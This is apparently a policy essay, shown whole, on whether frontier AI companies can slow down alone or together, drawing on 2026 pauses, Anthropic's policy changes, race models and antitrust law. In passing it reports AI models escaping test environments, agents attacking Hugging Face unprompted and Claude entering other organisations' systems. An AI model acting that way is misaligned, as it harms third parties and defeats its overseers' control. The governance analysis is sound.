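| Late July | OpenAI begins its two-week halt to some reinforcement learning |
| August 7 | OpenAI restricts work on Astra and delays its release |
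| August 18 | OpenAI discloses the two-week halt |
| August 31 | Anthropic discloses its partial pause |
| September 20 | An OpenAI model escapes again and the second pause begins |
| September 25 | OpenAI discloses the second pause |
| October 1 | OpenAI resumes training its most capable models |
| October 28 | Artificial Analysis ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first |
| November 5 | OpenAI announces GPT-6 Cyber |
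| November 18 | Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Google's new Gemini 4 Neon |
| November | Z.ai misses its planned date for GLM-5.5 |

On September 2, Nolan noted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal a pause. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents, and Anthropic stopped some training because it found them. Nothing suggests that it paused to match OpenAI. Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic distinguished safety decisions inside one company from coordination across the field, and described its own measures as safety decisions of that kind.

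Other developers had little chance to respond because they learned of most of the pauses late. OpenAI staff said at a security conference in early August that the company was slowing its research, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. But OpenAI disclosed the two-week halt only after it ended, and Anthropic disclosed its pause when most of the training was running again. Only OpenAI's second pause was public while it was under way, and it was public for just six days.

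Google is the rival most likely to have sped up. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, Artificial Analysis described the company's release schedule as still accelerating. But Google had probably started developing its autumn models well before anyone knew of the pauses, so the faster schedule is weak evidence that it was responding to them. Any advantage Google had was also short-lived, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both ahead of its latest model within three weeks.

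The Chinese developers made no obvious gains from the pauses either. Moonshot must have done most or all of the training for Kimi K3 before the first pause began. Z.ai's delay in November also suggests that they didn't benefit, although the new American chip restrictions and the steps against distillation could easily have hidden a small gain.

Any such gain would have been small. OpenAI's two pauses totaled about 25 days, so its rivals could have gained at most that much, even if the whole company had stopped work and they had copied nothing from it. That might change the order among American companies, but it is only about a seventh of a six-month lead over China, too little to show up in estimates of that lead.

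### What can be learned from short, partial pauses

The pauses of 2026 are good evidence that a frontier developer can stop some of its most important training for a few weeks and still rank near the top two months later. They are much weaker evidence about a longer or more complete stop. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that neither company was stopping altogether. A six-month pause could also use up most or all of the lead over China.

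OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, also paused at nearly the same time, so each lost less ground to the other in August than it would have lost to a competitor working at full speed. The summer was therefore closer to a small, accidental case of joint restraint than to a test of slowing down alone. OpenAI's September pause is a better test of slowing down alone because Anthropic had resumed most of its training by then, but that pause lasted only 11 days.

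Nobody knows what the two companies would have released without the pauses. Astra might have come out weeks earlier and kept Google out of first place in October, or OpenAI might have needed the time anyway. Google's progress can't show what OpenAI would have done without a pause, because the two companies differ in too many other ways. The rankings also wouldn't show a delay to the unreleased models that each company uses for its own research.

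The pauses are limited evidence of how developers would behave in other circumstances, because of the reasons behind them. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has good reason to stop and repair its systems whatever its rivals do. Nolan adds that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and that they seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without losing customers. Under those conditions, a short pause may have been in each company's own interest. Under a cap meant to give people time to study each new model, a company would have to hold back even when nothing had visibly gone wrong, and its competitors' progress would then be a much stronger reason to continue.

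OpenAI spent its first pause hardening its test environments, but a model still got out of one in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, had told Nolan at the start of that month that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. He welcomed the pauses as a first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

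OpenAI's policy on critical capabilities was partly predictable, since it had committed the company in advance to pause at a stated threshold. Anthropic had dropped a comparable promise in February, partly because its competitors might not stop. Neither Anthropic's pause of several weeks nor OpenAI's of two weeks followed a published schedule. Verification was even weaker, since almost all the public evidence that training stopped, and for as long as the companies say, comes from the companies themselves.

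## Is slowing down alone better than not slowing down?

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from September 2023, listed dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards that each would require. Anthropic promised to stop developing a model that was about to reach one of these levels before the safeguards were ready, even if no other developer paused. The company withdrew that promise on February 24, 2026, arguing that pausing alone could do more harm than good.

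### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the total risk depends on every developer. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It kept a narrower promise to delay if it has a clear lead or if its rivals are equally careful.

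Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In September, Jack Clark was still calling the slowdown a collective action problem (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*).

In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that it had trouble telling when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. A developer that paused on evidence like this would struggle to persuade anyone else to join it.

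A single company may also be unable to put some of the safeguards in place alone. The research institute RAND, which Anthropic cites, judges that its own highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" to meet and would probably require government help. A developer that promised to wait until it met this standard could wait for years.

The old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason to play down what its models could do. Declaring a model dangerous could have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, as Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The same incentive exists under any limit where the developer itself decides whether its model has crossed the line. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to keeping a promise that Anthropic wouldn't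 follow in practice.

A short pause would not necessarily have stopped Anthropic from doing safety research, because a company that pauses can still study its existing models. It loses access to newer ones, and perhaps the revenue that pays for the research, but how much it loses depends on how long it pauses. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger against an open-ended pause than against one lasting a few weeks, like those it and OpenAI later made that summer.

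### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic's old policy had an escape clause, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for an imminent global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger levels without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund conclude that the pledge was always conditional, and that the third version reversed the default. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could weaken if others were careless. It now starts without the most demanding safeguards and adds them if others do or if it is well ahead.

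Many people had understood the pledge to be firmer. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected their complaints in April in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had once rebuked a critic for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause. In 2026 Hubinger defended himself by saying that he had described the conditions for pausing but had never promised that Anthropic wouldn't change them.

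Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, went further, conceding that much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement. His concession makes it hard to deny that Anthropic let people rely on a stronger promise than it was willing to keep, even though the written policy always allowed for revisions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who questioned Thomas, added that the point of a commitment is to hold when circumstances are unfavourable.

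A developer can break a promise and still be right to drop it. Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon its old policy because it was unworkable, but that people should still hold the company to account. Mowshowitz took a similar view and worried about Anthropic's future promises. Other developers and governments now have less reason to believe Anthropic when it says it will hold back, and a careless competitor could become an excuse for taking almost any risk.

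The criticism returned in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The Center counted over 1,000 signatures within a week, from safety researchers but also from accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster and presumably did not want a pause. The statement is therefore better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for slowing down alone.

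### A worked example

Suppose that two developers are racing to build a system so powerful that the race ends when one of them finishes. If the more careful developer finishes first, there is a 10% risk of catastrophe. If its rival does, the risk is 20%. The careful developer finishes first with probability 0.6, so the total risk is:

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%

Now the careful developer slows down and uses the time to cut its own risk to 5%. Its chance of finishing first falls to q, and the total risk becomes:

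q × 5% + (1 − q) × 20% = 20% − 15% × q

This risk is below 14% only if q is above 0.4, which means the careful developer must lose less than a third of its original chance of finishing first. If q falls to 0.5, the total risk drops to 12.5% and the slowdown was worth it. If q falls to 0.3, the risk rises to 15.5%, and Anthropic's argument is correct. A developer months ahead could probably slow down for a while and keep q above 0.4, but one only weeks ahead would have much less room to do so.

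The answer depends heavily on the rival being twice as dangerous. If the rival's risk were also 10%, a developer that halved its own risk would lower the total as long as it had any chance of finishing first. A developer that refuses to slow down is therefore relying on its own judgement that it is safer than its rival, and it has commercial reasons to think so. If two developers each believe they are more careful than the other, both may conclude that they must not slow down, even though at least one of them is wrong about being more careful.

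The rival's risk could also change in response to the slowdown, and someone might care who wins as well as whether there is a catastrophe. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who argues that America can't pause because China won't, told reporters that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, according to Axios. The last row of the table covers a milder version of that view.

| Assumption | Chance of finishing first above which slowing helps |
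|---|---|
| The rival's risk stays at 20% | 0.40 |
| The rival takes more care and its risk falls to 17% | 0.25 |
| The rival rushes and its risk rises to 25% | 0.55 |
| The rival's risk stays at 20%, and a safe win for it is a quarter as bad as a catastrophe | 0.51 |

These figures hold only if the winner's system is the only one that can cause a catastrophe. If both developers will build dangerous systems whoever finishes first, and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one system causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Cutting the careful developer's risk from 10% to 5% lowers this to 24%, even if that developer finishes second.

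Jared Kaplan, as quoted by Mowshowitz, defended the new policy by describing a scenario in which others go ahead and Anthropic isn't "contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". Anthropic adds no risk only if its models cause no harm that other companies' models wouldn't have caused anyway. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Claude got into other organisations' systems. Neither company's incident made the other's less likely, so the condition wasn't met for these smaller incidents. It could still be met for a catastrophe that only the first superintelligence could cause.

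### Would a rival take more care or less?

The second row of the table shows how much a lone slowdown could help by changing the rival's behavior. If the rival's risk fell below 14%, the slowdown would lower the total risk even if the careful developer then had no chance of finishing first. A rival might take more care because it feels less pressure or wants to follow the example, but it might also rush because it sees a chance to get ahead.

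Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* based their choices partly on what their opponent had done in the previous round, so one player's safe choice could encourage the other to play safe. They were also more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. A leader that slows down therefore helps in two ways, by setting an example and by letting its rival catch up. But once the rival overtakes it, the former leader is behind and more tempted to develop unsafely. The experiment used a simplified race game, and companies with shareholders and safety staff may behave differently.

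The AI industry has followed Anthropic's example when doing so required little sacrifice. According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies have adopted safety frameworks similar to the one Anthropic published in 2023, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within a few months.

In one case, a framework also limited its developer's work. In August 2026, OpenAI's own rule on hacking ability required it to restrict work on Astra. OpenAI might have adopted such a rule without Anthropic's example. But Anthropic had dropped its own pledge by then, so a company's example may continue to influence others after the company abandons its commitment.

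In September, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all agreed with Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier within hours of its publication, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Trent regards the essay as marketing that protects Anthropic's position. Whatever Amodei's motives were, competitors can agree with an essay without slowing down, so their replies are weak evidence of who would follow if Anthropic slowed down.

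Williams and Freund think a pause would have been more persuasive than the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes. A company that stops shows that it takes the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. If a company reported that the risk was unacceptable but released the model anyway, the report would not provoke the same reaction. They also fear that other companies will treat the February decision as permission to weaken their own commitments.

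### What formal race models find

Economists and philosophers have built models to work out how careful a developer can be in a race. The earliest well-known model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 in a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

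Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − d. Overtaking would earn the follower almost s − d, while letting the leader win would earn it (1 − e)s, so it prefers to overtake if s is above d/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of d/e, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

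With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the enmity is only 0.5, it can double its safety level to 0.6. This makes precise the argument that a leader can use its lead to be safer. The safety level it can choose equals its lead when enmity is complete, and rises as enmity falls.

A leading developer that pauses alone may not have enough of a lead to get much alignment research done. In the forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) describes Anthropic's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control and then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month for that research.

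Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that adding teams can increase the danger. A developer may therefore reduce the pressure by dropping out, but the effect depends on which developer leaves. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety depends on the gap between the top two. If the second of three teams drops out, the leader is further ahead of its nearest rival and can take more precautions. If the leader drops out, the second and third teams race each other. When capabilities are randomly and uniformly distributed, the gap between those two is on average no larger than the gap between the original top two, so the leader's departure brings no extra safety.

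In Armstrong's model, the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A developer that announces its slowdown tells its rivals how close they are to catching up, which could encourage a follower to speed up. Visibility helped restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms could respond to a rival that sped up, whereas Armstrong's teams choose a level of safety only once. Openness is therefore more useful to a developer that can return to full speed than to one that has committed to a fixed pause.

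*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, is about competition between states. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), it combines the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race, where states weigh power against the risk of catastrophe, with two features of patent races, uncertainty and an advantage for whoever finishes first. Slowing down alone would ease the security dilemma by giving the rival less to fear. But the prize for finishing first would remain, and the rival would have a better chance of winning it.

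Roussel and colleagues address a lone slowdown most directly. In their model, a state either pauses completely, which removes the risk of losing control, or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. They calculate how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to the value of winning, for a state to prefer pausing while its rival keeps racing. In a case they call Subversion, the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe and has a high chance of winning anyway. The trailing state races because it fears catastrophe less and sees a small chance of overtaking.

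A lone pause can therefore be in the leading state's interest without making the world safe, because the other state might still build the dangerous system. The model also probably makes pausing look better than it is, because it assumes that a state that pauses removes all of its own risk. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to sprint is greatest when the two states are level, so their finding supports a pause less strongly for a US company a few weeks ahead of its competitors than for the United States with a lead of several months. A pause is also more attractive when winning is worth less, or when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible.

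In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival with nuclear weapons might attack the leader's data centres before the system was ready. The rival has less reason to attack if it thinks it can still win. A leading state that slows down keeps the race close, which might reduce the risk of war even if its rival continues.

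Katzke and Futerman don't recommend slowing down alone, however. Because they treat the race as an assurance game, most of their case for restraint would no longer apply if one side ignored it. Their warning about political power at home still would. They warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence might escape democratic checks, and that a government that rushes to build one in secret gives its public less say.

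### Responsibility for what one builds

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years as a researcher, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He was leaving the industry and urged other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

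Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work couldn't withstand competitive pressure. He did not call the work fake. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so it's difficult to dismiss his warning as an attempt to talk up the company's value.

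Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger stayed at the company, so the two men seem to have agreed about the danger but not about what they should do in response.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Someone who counts only outcomes will tell George to accept. Williams argued that this reasoning ignores each person's special responsibility for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do.

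The two views lead to different choices in the worked example. If the careful developer slows down until its chance of finishing first is 0.3, the risk that its own system causes a catastrophe falls from 6% to 1.5%, but the risk from its rival rises from 8% to 14%, so the total rises from 14% to 15.5%. A developer whose first duty is not to cause a catastrophe should slow down, but one that wants the lowest total risk should not. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed the same split in the arguments over Anthropic's policy, with critics tending to talk about promises and duties, and defenders about consequences.

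Responsibility for one's own actions is a stronger reason for an employee to resign than for a company to pause. Anthropic can replace one researcher, so Coxon's resignation probably made little difference to the race. A company that pauses can change who wins, and it bears some responsibility for that too, particularly if it has good reason to think its rival is more dangerous.

Consent also matters, because most of the people who would die in a catastrophe never agreed to the risk. A careful developer could answer that these people would prefer a 14% risk to a 15.5% one, and they probably would if its figures were right. But the developer produced those figures and profits from the choice they support. Coxon thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

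## Can competing companies bind themselves to slow down together?

A company that won't slow down alone can make its restraint depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published conditions of this kind. Anthropic promises to be more careful if its competitors are careful, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep the option of being less careful if their competitors are careless.

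### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic's conditional commitments are in an appendix to the policy that replaced its old pledge to pause. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, describes three scenarios. The two that could lead to a delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. It also qualifies if overall AI progress has doubled in speed, automated research is a plausible cause, and further acceleration looks likely.

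The second test measures the overall speed of progress. If automation doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, progress would continue at its old speed and the model would not qualify. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that in November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If METR was comparing actual progress with what people would have achieved without AI, this finding doesn't meet Anthropic's test by itself, even though it sounds close to the threshold.

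In the first scenario, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It then promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The top American companies are probably weeks apart, so Anthropic would rarely have the clear evidence that this promise requires.

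In the second scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a similar safety argument. Anthropic must match or exceed the protection those competitors provide, and delay its work until it does. If four competitors could make that argument and a fifth could not, Anthropic would not have to delay.

The third scenario requires only one competitor to introduce a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. In that case, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but it doesn't promise to wait until it has succeeded.

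The appendix therefore requires no delay in the situation Anthropic is most likely to face, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which leaves it free to decide either way.

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause for a time, provided that the other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to an article in Lawfare, an online legal publication. The company thought that several well-resourced developers would have to agree on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would oversee it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The June statement covers more situations than the appendix because it doesn't depend on highly capable models, but it is weaker because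 Anthropic made no promise.

### Promises that loosen

OpenAI's condition is in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that led it to restrict work on Astra. The April 2025 version allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements for a type of dangerous capability if another developer built or released a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this, and conclude that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

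In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

Neither clause mentions pace, but a developer with lower safety requirements has fewer reasons to stop and wait. If several developers have such clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to relax their requirements. OpenAI's promise to stay above the careless rival limits how far its requirements can fall, but that limit still depends on the rival. A promise like Anthropic's can't start this kind of decline.

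OpenAI's clause may nevertheless restrain OpenAI more than the appendix restrains Anthropic. Anthropic has to delay only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful, while OpenAI can relax its safeguards only after confirming that a rival is careless. Developers reveal little about their unreleased models, so both companies will usually lack such evidence, which leaves Anthropic free to carry on and OpenAI bound to keep its safeguards.

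### Who decides whether rivals are careful enough?

Each company judges for itself whether its rivals have met the condition. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack information about competitors and have to use its best judgement. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on its regular risk reports. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the board, must also approve the report.

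Outside reviewers have less power. They have 30 days to comment and can publish their disagreements, but they have no veto. Anthropic must commission a full outside review if a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits so much that other researchers couldn't assess it. The Trust can also ask for a review. Williams and Freund point out that the risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

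A company that wants to continue development has an incentive to conclude that its rivals are careless, or that there is too little evidence that they are careful. Anthropic seems to recognise this problem, and writes that ideally, third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are good enough. Until then, rivals have to trust Anthropic's interpretation of its own conditions, and those conditions can change. The board approves amendments after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July 2026, mostly in small ways.

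### Pacing the Frontier

The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government for help. Its 1,171 signatories include Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. No signatory promised to slow down, even on the condition that others did the same.

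John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. This matters in an assurance game, where each company will hold back only if it is confident the others will too. When the chief scientists of several rivals sign the same letter, each company has some reason to think the others share its worry. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

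### Amodei's three steps

Two months later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had become convinced because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face together without being told to. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment.

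Amodei's first step is for each frontier company to give outside evaluators employee-like access. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and would check whether the company was following its own safety practices. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support.

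In the third step, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. Amodei compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. He thought a country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

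Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow it down. Embedded evaluators could still make a later slowdown possible, because rivals would have more reason to believe Anthropic had slowed down if outsiders had watched it happen.

Sam Altman accepted the proposal's general aim and its first step, embedded evaluators. He called the evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too, adding that it didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. Musk made no promises, and his entire reply was "Dario is right", as Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right*. President Trump rejected the proposal within days as a gift to China and called its premise a "sick conspiracy".

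Some critics also objected to who was making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race. The leading company has the most to gain from a limit that keeps every company in its current place. That is a good reason not to let the leader write the limit, though it doesn't make the limit a bad idea.

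### What has happened since

The first step went ahead. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR had employee-like access. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes the Accord as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators. None of these measures limits how fast a company may build its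 next model. Amodei's essay, written two months after the signing, still proposed putting such a limit in new legislation, which suggests that the Accord doesn't contain one.

His proposed law would apply to all companies at or near the frontier. It would make them wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, and he recommended 60 to 90 days. It would also block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless their safety and security had improved to match.

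Anthropic immediately adopted a wait, but set it at 14 days. During that time it can use a new model for safety and security work but not for research that makes future models more capable. If a company produced a new generation every four months and the wait stopped all of its capability research, it would lose about 12% of its research time with a 14-day wait and 50% to 75% with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The actual loss is smaller in both cases because researchers can keep using the previous model. The gap between the two waits gives some idea of how much further Amodei is prepared to go if his competitors have to do the same.

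Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considered six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay, which makes it a better guide than the summer's pauses to how a company might behave under a cap.

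Investors didn't punish Anthropic for saying that it would hold back. The company had gone public earlier in November at $83 a share, and the price had since dipped below that. On the morning of the announcement it was up about 8%, at $98.85. One morning's trading doesn't show what investors would do if Anthropic fell behind.

None of these steps depends on what rivals do. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments, so they are also easy to reverse.

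### Five companies that wait for each other

Suppose five companies would each slow down once a certain number of the others had. Company A doesn't need anyone else to go first, B needs one other company, C needs two, D needs three and E needs four. A slows down, B sees this and joins, C sees that two companies have slowed and joins too, and so on until all five have slowed.

Now suppose that A also wants one other company to go first. Nobody starts, although all five would still be willing to slow down together. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this effect in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using the example of a crowd of 100 people who might riot. If the first person is willing to riot alone, the second needs one other rioter, the third needs two, and so on, everybody riots. If the second person needs two others instead of one, only the first person riots. So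 AI companies that all keep racing may still be quite close to slowing down.

A contract that takes effect only if all five companies sign would solve the problem. A company loses nothing by signing if the others refuse. If everyone signs, each company has four others slowing down with it, which is enough even for E. But any one company can block the contract by refusing to sign. The table shows when a smaller agreement would be enough.

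| Others that A, B, C, D and E each need | Who slows without an agreement | Smallest agreement that gets all five to slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | All five | None needed |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Nobody | A and B |
| 0, 1, 3, 3, 4 | A and B | C and D |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | Nobody | All five |

In the second row, A and B agree to slow down together, so each has the one partner it wants. C then joins, followed by D and E. In the third row, the slowdown stalls after two companies join, and an agreement between C and D restarts it. The last row is closest to what Anthropic has said, because its June statement depends on the other developers at or near the frontier, with no exception for a holdout. If every company took that position, only an agreement among all of them would work.

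The number of rivals that must join also depends on how large the slowdown is. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait without requiring anyone to join, but it might accept a 90-day wait only if all its rivals did too. A company could publish a graded offer, such as promising to wait 14 days regardless, 30 days if two rivals do the same, and 60 days if four do.

*The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Repeated Public Goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) studies offers like these, in which each person offers to contribute a certain amount if the total reaches a certain level. People can word their offers so that nobody can take advantage of them. If they do, and keep switching to offers that leave them better off, the only stable results are efficient ones, in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. For AI companies, an auditor could collect the offers in confidence and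 announce only the result, so no company would have to reveal that it had been willing to slow down when the others weren't.

Not everyone responds to such offers. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr asked students how much they would give to a shared fund for each amount that others gave. About half gave more when others did, and nearly a third gave nothing regardless. Companies may behave differently from students, but one committed free rider among five would block a contract that all five must sign. An agreement that takes effect with four signatures is less likely to fail, provided that the four can tolerate the fifth staying out.

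AI researchers could make a similar pledge as individuals. Each would promise to stop working on more capable models once, say, half of the researchers at the leading companies had promised the same. Anthropic could replace Jacob Coxon but would struggle to replace half of its research staff at once. More than a thousand people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so researchers can organise across rival companies. But signing a letter is much easier than giving up a job, and employers could offer wavering researchers more money to stay.

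### Why the contract may be illegal

A contract among competitors to build more slowly could break US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it. They treat a few kinds, mainly agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, without considering whether the agreement did more good than harm. Companies can face fines of $100 million or more, executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

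A rate cap leaves each company free to sell its existing models without limit, so a court might not treat it as an ordinary limit on output. But customers would wait longer for better products because competitors had agreed to delay them. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the leading American car makers and their trade association over a similar agreement to delay the development of pollution-control equipment. The parties settled without a trial.

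Even if a court applied the rule of reason, it would probably reject the defence that the pause makes people safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen one of them. They argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not defend their agreement by arguing that it wasn't. AI companies that agreed to pause because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. A better argument would be that the pause improved competition, for example by giving customers products they could trust, but this is harder to show for a pause than for a shared safety test.

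Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so if one of the five companies broke the contract, the others might be unable to sue it.

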